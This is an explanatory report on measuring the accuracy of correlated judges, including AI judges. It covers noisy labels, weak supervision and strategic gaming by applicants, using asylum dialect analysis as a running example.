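With this correlation, adding more judges could never raise the effective number of independent judges above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, nine independent judges reached about 94%. All nine actual judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

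Kohli's reference standard was the majority opinion of 100 people, and the items were chosen to include many on which people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall. Neither Dawid–Skene nor giving more weight to accurate judges closed more than 11% of the shortfall.

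These correlations are large enough to matter for the three-judge calculation. If two judges are wrong at rates *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then:

share both get wrong = *w*₁*w*₂ + *ρ* × √(*w*₁(1 − *w*₁) × *w*₂(1 − *w*₂))

For judges 1 and 2 in the example, this is 2% + 0.25 × 12% = 5%. A correlation of 0.25 inflated judge 1's estimated accuracy from 90% to 95%, and the average correlation in Kohli's panel was higher.

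### Finding judges with different mistakes

One way to try to reduce shared errors is to combine AI models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 models from five families. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity, then counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

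The formula above explains why the benefit was so small. Two judges who are each wrong 30% of the time will both be wrong on 9% of cases even if their errors are unrelated. Replacing a judge with a more independent but less accurate one can therefore leave the number of shared mistakes unchanged or increase it.

Judges that use different kinds of evidence should do better than several that all listen to the same recording. An asylum office could combine speech analysis with questions about local geography, for instance. But a woman who left Syria at seven may have a foreign accent and know little about Syria, and a determined impostor can rehearse the accent and study the geography. The two checks would then be wrong about the same people. A relative's school records would be more independent, since leaving young or rehearsing an accent doesn't change them.

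### Modelling the dependence

Statisticians can instead include shared errors in the model. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes two common ways to do this. One adds a term for each pair of tests that may err together, and the other adds a hidden trait of the patient, such as disease severity, that affects several tests at once.

Allowing every pair among four judges to share errors, separately for true and false claims, adds 12 unknowns to the original nine. That makes 21 unknowns to estimate from only 15 observed numbers, so somebody has to decide which judges are likely to share errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends basing that decision on knowledge of how the tests work, such as whether two of them measure the same substance in the blood.

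In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, allowing for dependence between the tests' errors reduced precision only slightly, and even a model that wrongly assumed independence did much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. But in a simulation the researcher knows how the errors arose. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found it nearly impossible with real data to tell competing models of dependence apart, although the choice between them affects the estimated error rates.

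The same problem arises when a developer asks one AI model the same question many times, because the answers are not independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) presents a method for modeling the correlation between repeated answers. Under some conditions the method needs no verified labels, but its estimates depend more heavily on the statistical model's assumptions.

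Verifying a few cases helps much more than using a more sophisticated model. Albert and Dodd found that verifying the true status of even a small percentage of patients made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed dependence between tests. For AI judges, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines human labels with limits on how bad a judge's error rates can be. The limits helped most when labels were scarce, though they introduced a small bias. To get verified cases, an asylum office would need to choose some applicants at random and investigate them far more thoroughly than usual.

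### Bounds and alarms

An office that cannot justify any assumption about shared errors can still sometimes show that its judges are making mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues gave AI models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and the office can establish this without knowing which claim is true.

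Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared error. In tests on three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false. The method could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. Two analysts who mistake a Syrian boy for an Egyptian would pass this check, since they would call him Egyptian however the office phrased the question. Gorbett and colleagues also prove that no label-free method can give a higher minimum without further assumptions. Dawid–Skene makes such an assumption, and its estimate of shared error on film reviews was too low for most pairs of models.

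Disagreement between judges provides another minimum number of errors. When two judges give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong. If they disagree about 45 of 100 cases, they have made at least 45 errors between them. They cannot both be 80% accurate, because they would then have made only 40. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build an alarm. A computer goes through every possible number of correct answers in each category and checks whether all the judges could have met a required standard. If none of these possibilities would allow it, at least one judge has failed, but the alarm cannot identify which. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) describes three AI models grading a fourth's arithmetic. One pair disagreed too often for both to have met the standard.

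The principle is sound, but Corrada-Emmanuel's worked example in the 2025 paper is flawed. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the first answer, the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that, whatever the correct choices were, at least one grader must have been less than 50% accurate in some category. But the published counts are consistent with the second grader always being right. In that case, the first grader would have been right about 3 of the 4 comparisons that the first answer won, 10 of the 18 that the second answer won, and all 3 ties, so both graders would have been above 50% in every category. Judged by human votes, both graders did fall below 50% in at least one category, but their disagreements alone do not prove it.

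Such an alarm does not go off when judges agree on a mistake. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that complete agreement does not rule out any evaluation, including one in which every judge is always wrong. The alarm is more useful where disagreement is common, as it is between official language analysts and the experts who re-examine their cases. Suppose the two agree on 60 of 100 cases, the top of Verrips's estimate, and both give a definite answer every time. They must then have made at least 40 errors between them, so one side was wrong in at least 20 cases. This holds only if both were answering the same question.

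## Training and testing with labels known to contain errors

If official analysts and outside experts disagree about 40 of 100 cases, an asylum office can be sure some of the verdicts in its files are wrong. It may still want to train or test software on those verdicts, because it has thousands of them and very few cases where it knows the truth. Machine learning researchers have studied this problem since the 1980s. Their methods work well when the errors follow a simple pattern, so the office needs to know whether its errors do.

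### Random, class-dependent and case-dependent errors

Label errors are *random* if every record is equally likely to be wrong, as when a clerk mistypes one record in 20 regardless of what it says. Errors are *class-dependent* if their rate depends only on the true label. For example, officials who give people the benefit of the doubt might record 30% of false claims as true, but only 10% of true claims as false. Errors are *case-dependent* if they also depend on other facts about the case. For example, an analyst may label most Syrians correctly but mislabel most of those who spent their teens in Egypt.

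A table of flip probabilities, which researchers call a noise transition matrix, describes class-dependent errors completely. For the officials above, it is:

| | Recorded as true | Recorded as false |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 90% | 10% |
| False claims | 30% | 70% |

Someone who knows the table can apply Rogan and Gladen's correction to each group of applicants with similar speech. For example, if the officials recorded 40% of a group's claims as false, half of the group lied. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) gives the version for any number of labels, which multiplies the recorded shares by the inverse of the table.

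By the same arithmetic, random errors do relatively little harm. An ordinary program labels a claim false when officials recorded most similar claims as false. With the table above, that happens only when more than two thirds of those claims are false, so the program misses many liars. But if officials instead mislabel 20% of true claims and 20% of false ones, they record most of a group as false exactly when most of it is false. With enough data, the program then gives the same answers as it would with perfect labels.

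Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, found a similar difference in practice. They trained a small model to sort messages, for example by the department that should handle them, on 2,818 examples that a large language model had written and labelled. Replacing 10% of the labels with random wrong ones made no detectable difference to accuracy. Replacing 20% at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, but replacing 20% with the option that the small model was already most likely to confuse with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run. They also used the test messages to find the confusing options, which may exaggerate the harm.

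### Correcting the penalty

Training a classifier means adjusting it to reduce a penalty, called the *loss*, for answers that don't match the labels. If some labels are wrong, the program receives penalties for right answers. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to change the penalties so that class-dependent errors cancel out on average:

corrected penalty = [(1 − *k*) × *L*(recorded label) − *j* × *L*(other label)] ÷ (1 − *j* − *k*)

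*L* is the ordinary penalty the program would receive if the label in brackets were correct. When a claim is recorded as true, *j* is the share of true claims that officials record as false (10%), and *k* is the share of false claims that they record as true (30%). When a claim is recorded as false, *j* is 30% and *k* is 10%.

Suppose the ordinary penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the program answers "true" and the record agrees, the corrected penalty is (70% × 0 − 10% × 1) ÷ 60%, or −0.17, which is a small reward. The full set is:

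| Program's answer | Recorded as true | Recorded as false |
|---|---|---|
| True | −0.17 | 1.50 |
| False | 1.17 | −0.50 |

When the program answers "true" about many honest applicants, 90% of whom officials recorded correctly, its average penalty is 90% × −0.17 + 10% × 1.50 ≈ 0. When it gives the same answer about liars, 30% of whom officials recorded as honest, the average is 30% × −0.17 + 70% × 1.50 ≈ 1. The penalties are therefore right on average, even though nobody knows which records are wrong.

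The correction becomes unreliable as the records get less accurate. With flip rates of 40% and 50%, the formula divides by 0.1 instead of 0.6, so chance variation in a few records can have a large effect. When the two rates add to 100%, the records contain no information about who lied. Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy on artificial data after flipping 40% of the labels, but they flipped them the way the method assumes.

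Most of these methods also aim for high overall accuracy. An office that mainly wants to avoid flagging honest applicants needs a different method, such as the one in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), which controls particular kinds of error separately.

Finding the flip probabilities is harder. Natarajan and colleagues assumed in their proofs that these were known, and chose them in their experiments by trying different values. Other researchers use *anchor points*, which are cases whose true label is certain. Suppose 200 applicants later produced genuine Syrian passports, and the office had recorded 20 of their claims as false. The estimate for the first row of the table would then be 10%, if people who obtain passports are no easier to judge than others. Estimating the second row would require applicants who had certainly lied.

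Without anchor points or a similar assumption, the records are not enough to determine the table of error rates. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) describes a method that uses only the faulty labels. It still assumes that the chance of each error depends only on a person's true class, and that officials give each label more often to people who belong to that class than to people in any other class.

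Even a perfect table would not identify which records are wrong. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) presents a way to estimate which predictions are likely wrong, but it also requires a model of how the labels went wrong.

### Finding suspect labels

*Confident learning* is a procedure for picking out the records that someone should recheck. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe these steps:

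1. Split the data into parts, and train a model on all but one of them. Use it to predict the labels in the remaining part. Repeat until every case has a prediction from a model that did not see its label.
2. For each label, average the probability that the models give it among the cases recorded with that label. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Treat a case as suspect if the probability of a different label reaches that label's threshold. If several labels qualify, choose the most probable one.
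4. Count the suspect cases for each pair of recorded and probable labels, which gives an estimate of the flip table.
5. Remove or recheck the suspect cases and train again.

Suppose the models give recordings labeled Egyptian an average probability of 90% of being Egyptian, but give recordings labeled Levantine an average probability of only 70% of being Levantine. With these averages as thresholds, a recording labeled Egyptian is flagged if its probability of being Levantine is 75%, because that is above the Levantine threshold. A recording labeled Levantine with a 75% probability of being Egyptian is not flagged, because 75% is below the Egyptian threshold. Separate thresholds keep the procedure from flagging too many labels in a category that is hard to classify.

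Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the procedure to ten popular test sets and asked online workers to check the suspect labels. On average, 51% of the labels checked were wrong. Suspect labels therefore need checking before they are changed. The procedure also misses errors. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the workers confirmed errors in about 6% of the labels. Experts then examined a sample of the images that the procedure had not picked out and found problems with 16% of them, which suggests a total nearer 20%.

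Newer methods are better at ranking suspect labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports a test on small photographs in which researchers had made about 20% of the labels wrong. The new method ranked a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one 99% of the time, compared with 92% for confident learning. On text, the new method averaged only 72%. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) points out that people who relabel suspect cases may introduce new errors.

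Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's true class, which makes it risky for asylum records. If analysts have recorded nearly every Syrian who grew up in Egypt as Egyptian, the models learn to do the same, and the method flags the few correct labels instead of the wrong ones. Removing all the flagged cases would then delete the only examples from which the models could learn to recognize such people.

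### Writing rules instead of labels

When no cases have been labelled, people can write rough rules that label them automatically. Training a classifier on many of these unreliable labels is called *weak supervision*. *Data Programming* (2016) introduced one version, and *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) implemented it as a software system.

*The Lean Data Scientist* (2022) gives the example of a spam filter. One rule labels an email as spam if it contains a web link, and another does so if it asks for a money transfer. A third labels it as not spam if the sender is in the user's contacts. A rule gives no label when it doesn't apply. Snorkel runs all the rules on many emails and estimates each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree, much as statisticians do with human judges.

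It then weighs the rules' labels. Suppose half of all emails are spam, the two spam rules are right 70% and 60% of the time, the contacts rule is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If all three apply to an email, the odds that it is spam are:

(70 ÷ 30) × (60 ÷ 40) × (10 ÷ 90) = 0.39

A majority vote of the rules would have labeled the email spam, but Snorkel gives it a 28% probability of being spam and trains a classifier on many such labels. The classifier can learn from words that no rule mentions, so it can also classify emails to which no rule applies.

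In a user study by Ratner and colleagues, specialists built models 2.8 times as fast with Snorkel as with hand labelling. The Snorkel models performed 45.5% better on average than models trained on seven hours of hand labelling. However, Snorkel's weighting of rules doesn't always beat a majority vote. According to *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021), that depends on the number of rules.

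A linguist could write similar rules for Arabic recordings, such as "*miš* for 'not' suggests Egypt" and "*banadora* for 'tomato' suggests Syria". But these rules would tend to be wrong about the same speakers, since a Syrian teenager who picked up one Egyptian form in Cairo has probably picked up others. Snorkel is designed to estimate which rules err together, but it has to do this without data on where any speaker is from.

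Language models now do much of the labeling. *DALL* (2026) describes a system in which they refine labeling rules and correct labels under human supervision. Developers also ask language models to label cases directly, and the models' mistakes are rarely random. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) found that corrections worked best when they matched the model's own pattern of mistakes, which required a small set of clean labels to measure.

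Taking a vote among several language models may not help, because they share many mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

### How wrong labels distort a test

Errors in test labels can make the worse of two classifiers look better. Suppose classifier A is 95% accurate, and 10% of the test labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to its mistakes. With only two possible labels, A matches the recorded label when both are right (95% × 90% = 85.5%) or both are wrong (5% × 10% = 0.5%), so it appears to be 86% accurate. Classifier B has learned to copy the label-maker exactly, including the mistakes, so it appears to be 100% accurate when its real accuracy is 90%.

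| Classifier | Real accuracy | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 86% |
| B | 90% | 100% |

B could win without copying every mistake. For two labels:

test score = 100% − classifier's error rate − label error rate + 2 × share that both get wrong

If B and the labels are each wrong in about 10% of cases, B scores about 80% plus twice the percentage of cases that both get wrong. B therefore scores higher than A when B and the labels are both wrong in more than 3% of cases. If B's errors were unrelated to the errors in the labels, we would expect both to be wrong in about 1% of cases.

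When a classifier's errors are unrelated to the labels' errors, a tester can recover its true accuracy by subtracting the label error rate from its score and dividing the result by one minus twice that rate. For A, (86% − 10%) ÷ 80% gives the correct 95%. The same calculation for B gives an impossible 112.5%, which would warn the tester that something was wrong. But if B and the labels were both wrong on only 4% of cases, B would score 88%, and the correction would give a believable but too high 97.5%.

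A classifier that scores above the accuracy of its test labels may be reproducing the labellers' errors. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset of telephone speech, estimates that its labels are about 97.1% accurate and warns that a much higher score would mean agreeing with those errors. Its best model scored 86%.

Random label errors are much less likely to change a ranking. In tests for *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a set of programming problems for AI models, error rates of up to about 15% caused very few reversals in the ranking. Random errors lower every model's score together, so the differences between the models remain.

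The errors in ImageNet were less random. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers and found that correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking. But on the mislabelled images alone, the correction moved a large model called NASNet from first place to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 from last to first. Part of this reversal comes from the comparison itself, because an answer that matches the old label on one of these images cannot match the new one. But the result also suggests that the larger models had learned more of the labellers' habits. ResNet-18 would also have beaten the larger ResNet-50 overall if mislabelled images had made up about 9% of the test instead of 3%.

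Using an AI model's answers as the true labels causes a similar distortion. Kim and colleagues scored models against the answers of another model. Models less accurate than the one supplying the answers scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low, because their correct answers counted as mistakes whenever the supplied answer was wrong.

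Even unrelated label errors can make a detection rate look much too low when the cases to be detected are rare. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a test on 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 were ill. They assumed that a language model, working from radiologists' reports, had correctly labelled everyone who was ill but had also labelled 900 of the 9,000 healthy patients as ill. A diagnostic system that made no mistakes would detect only 1,000 of the 1,900 patients labelled ill, so its detection rate would appear to be 53%. Tests of software for catching false claims would have the same problem, since most claims are probably true.

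### When the people classified supply the labels

Suppose an office trains dialect software on old recordings, each labeled with the nationality the applicant gave. Some labels are wrong because some applicants lied. Unlike a clerk's errors, these occur where people expect to gain by lying and think they can succeed. For example, a Jordanian whose speech is close to Syrian has a better chance of passing as Syrian than an Algerian does.

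The following numbers are invented:

| Speech | Syrians | Others | Others who claim to be Syrian | Total claiming to be Syrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levantine | 300 | 100 | 40 | 340 |
| Maghrebi | 0 | 100 | 5 | 5 |

Overall, 45 of the 200 non-Syrians lied, a flip rate of 22.5%. If the office knew this rate and applied it to everyone, it would estimate 323 Syrians among the Levantine speakers and −23 among the Maghrebi speakers. The total of 300 is correct, but the estimates for both groups are wrong. The office would infer only 17 false claims among the Levantine speakers, when there were 40.

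The flip rate also changes with policy. If Germany made it harder for Syrians to get protection, fewer people would pretend to be Syrian. Suppose only 10 of the 100 Jordanians claimed to be Syrian the following year. An office still using the old rate would infer 26 false claims among the Levantine speakers instead of 10, so its correction would now be too large, where before it had been too small.

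Two other assumptions fail. Natarajan and colleagues mention deliberately corrupted labels in their introduction, but their guarantees require each label to flip independently. A smuggler who gives 50 clients the same story produces 50 related errors. Northcutt and colleagues assume that the information used to predict the label contains no errors, but an impostor may change his accent along with his stated nationality.

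A classifier trained on these labels learns to label the speech of successful impostors as Syrian. If the office then tests it on labels from the same source, these mistakes count as correct, as classifier B's did.

Some methods allow for case-dependent errors. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) explains that the corrected penalty still works when each case has its own flip table, provided those tables are known. But *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) notes that the data cannot identify these tables without further constraints. Its own constraint is that similar cases have similar flip probabilities. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists other constraints, such as an upper limit on the error rate or a small number of shared tables combined differently for each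 case.

These assumptions are plausible for photographs, where a blurred picture of a wolf may look like a dog to anyone, but they are harder to defend for lies. Two Jordanians with the same accent may have different reasons to lie if one applied before a change of policy and the other after it. The software could account for the date, but not for an unrecorded debt to a smuggler or a cousin's advice. The assumed limit on the error rate also fails if most people in some group are lying, and an office cannot rule that out from what they say.

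### What a small verified sample adds

An office can avoid modelling the lies if it finds out the truth about a random sample of applicants. Suppose 17% of its 1,000 claims were originally labelled false. It thoroughly investigates 100 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 10 are false, although 18 had been labelled false. The original labels overstated the rate of false claims in the sample by 8 percentage points, so the office subtracts 8 from 17 and estimates that 9% of all claims are false.

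This is a simple form of *prediction-powered inference*. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that the method works even with a biased judge, because the judge's errors can be measured in the sample. It therefore works even when errors cluster among the people with most to gain. The sample must be randomly selected and its answers reliable, so it can't consist of applicants who volunteer to prove their origin.

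Cheap but inaccurate labels cannot greatly reduce the need for verified ones. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied the use of one AI model to judge another. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, its labels can at best halve the number of verified labels needed.

Small samples also contain few liars. If only 10 of the 100 verified claims are false, a detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 25 points. The office can include more liars by investigating a larger share of flagged applicants. If it investigates half of them and a tenth of the others, for example, it should then count each flagged case twice and each unflagged case ten times. It must still investigate some people who were not flagged, or it will repeat the mistake of the polygraph studies that relied on confessions.

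The sample has to come from the people whose results the office wants to correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating an AI judge's error rates from verified answers and applying Rogan and Gladen's correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing those rates for a different model can make the results less accurate. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. An AI judge's uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind.

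The judge was much worse at recognising Gemma's mistakes than Qwen's, and the correction magnified the difference. When Fiedler used prediction-powered inference with verified answers from each model separately, Gemma came out ahead by 14.9 points, about three times the real gap. By the same reasoning, an office should not use error rates measured on Iraqis to correct its figures for Syrians, or last year's rates after a policy change.

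A few verified cases can also test an assumption that no amount of unverified data can. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) considers AI judges that prefer longer answers. Some trusted labels can show whether such a judge is biased towards length or the longer answers really are better, which the judge's comparisons alone cannot show.

Even a thorough investigation will sometimes fail to establish whether an asylum claim is true. Suppose the office settles 80 of its 100 sampled cases and finds that the old label was wrong in 8 of them. If it ignores the other 20, it will report an error rate of 10%. The real rate in the sample could be from 8% to 28%, and the unsettled cases may well include the most skilful liars.

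## Testing against people who try to pass

Once applicants learn what an office checks, they can prepare for it, and an error rate measured earlier may no longer hold. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a school that wants to admit promising pupils. Children whose parents own many books tend to do better at school, so the school could use the number of books to predict how well a child will do. If parents find out, they can buy books that nobody reads, and the school's predictions would get worse even though its formula hadn't changed.

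### A game in two moves

Hardt and colleagues describe this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury first publishes a rule for who passes. Contestant then decides whether to spend effort or money changing what Jury measures, and wants to pass while spending as little as possible. Jury wants to classify people correctly according to what they were like before they changed anything.

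Suppose dialect software scores each recording from 0 to 1 for how Syrian it sounds, and an office accepts scores of 0.5 or more. Passing is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising the score takes effort of 5 per unit, measured on the same scale. A man who naturally scores 0.4 can reach 0.5 with an effort of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is less than passing is worth. A man who naturally scores 0.2 would need an effort of 1.5, so he doesn't try. Applicants will raise their scores by at most 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, so people who naturally score between 0.3 and 0.5 can now pass.

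The office could raise the mark to 0.7, which puts it out of their reach. But honest people who score between 0.5 and 0.7 will then fail unless they practise sounding more Syrian. These counts are invented:

| Natural score | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 120 | 15 |
| Above 0.7 | 750 | 5 |

The error rates depend on the mark and on who adapts:

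| Pass mark | Who adapts | Detection rate | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nobody | 80% | 3% |
| 0.5 | Impostors only | 40% | 3% |
| 0.7 | Impostors only | 80% | 17% |
| 0.7 | Everyone | 80% | 3% |

A tester who measured the software before anyone adapted would report a detection rate of 80%, but the rate would fall to 40% in use. Hardt and colleagues assume that everyone adapts when it is worthwhile, in which case raising the mark restores the original error rates. However, honest applicants may not realise they need to practise. If only the impostors adapt, raising the mark catches 40 more of them but flags 120 more honest people.

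Honest people who do adapt also bear a cost. Someone who naturally scores 0.6 must give up half of what passing is worth to prove something true. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the *social burden* as the average cost of passing for people who deserve to pass. It proves that, for a broad class of costs, an institution always increases this burden when it gains accuracy by guarding against gaming.

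The burden can also fall unequally. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a higher cutoff would burden them more. Among Syrian applicants, those who left home as children would probably be the most affected. Milli and colleagues suggest that institutions should often settle for a cutoff between one that ignores gaming and one that fully guards against it.

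Another defence is to rely on features that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tried this on 7,076 user tips from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer can easily add words but loses income by removing a link. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and the estimates of how hard each change was for them were wrong. However, the researchers calculated how spammers would respond and did not observe real responses. An office that wanted to do the same for speech would need to know which features of a dialect are hard to imitate.

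### How well people imitate a dialect

Words are probably the easiest to change, since an Egyptian can learn to say *banadora* for "tomato" in a minute. Sounds are harder, but some people can change those too. In *Variable robustness of nonstandard /r/ in English* (1999), Lindsey and Hirson studied five English speakers with an unusual *r*. Three of them produced a standard *r* when imitating another accent.

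Some speakers also seem able to imitate whole dialects. *A Switch of Dialect as Disguise* (Sjöström, Eriksson and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which Markham asked Swedes to read aloud in dialects that were not their own. Some sounded natural and hid their own dialect. In Markham's *Prosodic Imitation*, listeners had difficulty telling imitated speech from spontaneous speech.

Goodman, Crema and colleagues (2024) ran a large experiment, reported in *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*. Volunteers with seven accents from Britain and Ireland, including those of Glasgow, Belfast and Essex, read sentences aloud and then imitated one another's accents. Listeners heard equal numbers of real and fake recordings and decided which were fake. They were right in 62% of 12,290 judgements, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Listeners who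 spoke the accent themselves were right about 68% of the time, and everyone else about 61%. In a follow-up with a larger set of responses from around the world, Goodman and Foley (2025) again found that native listeners did better overall.

The 62% is an overall accuracy figure, so it doesn't show how often listeners missed a fake and how often they doubted a real speaker. The test also differed from an asylum interview. The recordings lasted about two seconds, which gave listeners little evidence, and Goodman and colleagues had picked the best imitations. However, the imitators were amateurs who had two tries at each sentence and no reward for fooling anyone.

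Arabic listeners seem to do much better with longer samples. Goodman and colleagues report results from Hoskin and Foulkes, then unpublished, in which Syrians correctly judged whether a speaker was Syrian about 90% to 100% of the time. Other Arabic listeners correctly rejected 85% to 88% of the non-Syrians. But an Egyptian who has rehearsed for a month is harder to identify than one who is speaking normally. Hoskin's doctoral thesis on the same subject, *Shifting the Burden* (2022), found "remarkably little" experimental work that bears directly on asylum cases.

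Hoskin proposes an additional test in which the applicants do the listening. Someone who claims to be Syrian would hear several recordings and say which speakers were Syrian. Practising an accent would not help much, but other Arabic speakers are already good at this task. If Syrians are right 95% of the time and other Arabic speakers 86%, a Syrian would get 19 out of 20 on average and another Arabic speaker about 17, so a short test would misclassify many of them. Harder recordings might separate the two groups better.

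All of these experiments used human listeners, so they don't show how well imitation works on software. DIAS may pick up details of sound that no imitator thinks to change. It may also miss something that would immediately make a Syrian suspicious, such as a strange choice of words. The task could help an impostor too, because applicants describe a picture. If BAMF uses the same picture for long enough, people who have seen it can tell others, and an impostor can memorize a description from a Syrian friend.

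### Disguise and ordinary adjustment

Everyone adjusts their speech to the person they are talking to, so a change in someone's speech is not in itself a sign of deceit. Sikveland (2006) recorded people talking to native and non-native speakers of their language. They talked more slowly and pronounced their vowels more distinctly with the non-native speakers. People can also make their speech less like an interviewer's. Goodman and colleagues cite a 1977 experiment in which Welsh people strengthened their Welsh accents when an aggressive English interviewer questioned them.

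The law firm Duncan Lewis describes a British case that depended on this distinction. A Palestinian man from Al-Yarmouk, a district of Damascus, alternated between Palestinian and other pronunciations during his recording. The language report gave two possible explanations: he was trying to mask his natural accent, or he had lived in a mixed community. The immigration authority chose the first. His lawyers argued that he had grown up with Palestinian parents and neighbours but had also heard Syrian accents at school and on television.

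A tester cannot settle such a case from the mixture without recordings of both honest people from Al-Yarmouk and people faking one of the accents. The tester could start by recording honest speakers twice, once chatting with a relative and once answering an official's questions. The difference between the two recordings would show how much honest people adjust their speech.

### Whether to keep the method secret

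In 2022 a researcher asked BAMF for its data protection assessment of DIAS, which covers possible attacks on the system and the safeguards against them. BAMF refused, explaining in its reply, *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2022), that applicants who knew how the software worked could practise "phonetic and syntactic" features and adapt their speech to a favourable country of origin. It relied on a 2015 Bavarian judgment about internal guidance on countries of origin, which found that applicants who knew the guidance might shape their stories to fit it. BAMF argued that it did not have to prove anyone would succeed, because the law allows it to refuse if disclosure would merely make its work harder.

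The danger is real, but it doesn't justify every kind of secrecy. An impostor who wants to sound Syrian will practise Syrian speech whether or not he has read about the software, and published grammars describe most of what he needs. Only narrower details are worth hiding, such as which features carry the most weight. In a 2018 answer, the German government went further and classified the number of recordings in each dialect model, arguing that the figures could help people prepare a deception. Yet it publicly stated in the same answer that the Levantine model was the best developed.

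Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the results. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) found that when people have to guess the rule from how others were classified, a small mistake in the guess can cause many errors.

Suppose the office uses the mark of 0.7 for the invented applicants above but keeps it secret, and they conclude from their friends' results that it is 0.65. Everyone who adapts will stop at 0.65 and fail. The office flags all 120 honest people between 0.5 and 0.7, who would have passed had they known the mark. It makes 155 errors per 1,000 applicants instead of 50. Ghalme and colleagues call this increase in the error rate, here 10.5 percentage points, the *price of opacity*. In their experiments with loan data, secrecy most harmed people with few social connections,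 who had fewer results to learn from.

Keeping the mark secret can also help the office. If the mark stays at 0.5 and only impostors adapt, those who guess that it is 0.45 will all fail, and the detection rate will stay at 80%. Secrecy therefore helps most when honest people have no need to adapt. But many honest applicants do try to adapt, like the boy from near Damascus who corrected his Cairo *g* in the middle of a sentence.

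Critics also object that outsiders cannot test a method they know nothing about. Verfassungsblog complains that applicants cannot examine how DIAS reached its result, and that BAMF gave brief, evasive answers to a researcher's detailed questions. Even if BAMF is right about the risk of rehearsal, without outside testing the public has to take its word that secrecy is protecting a check that works.

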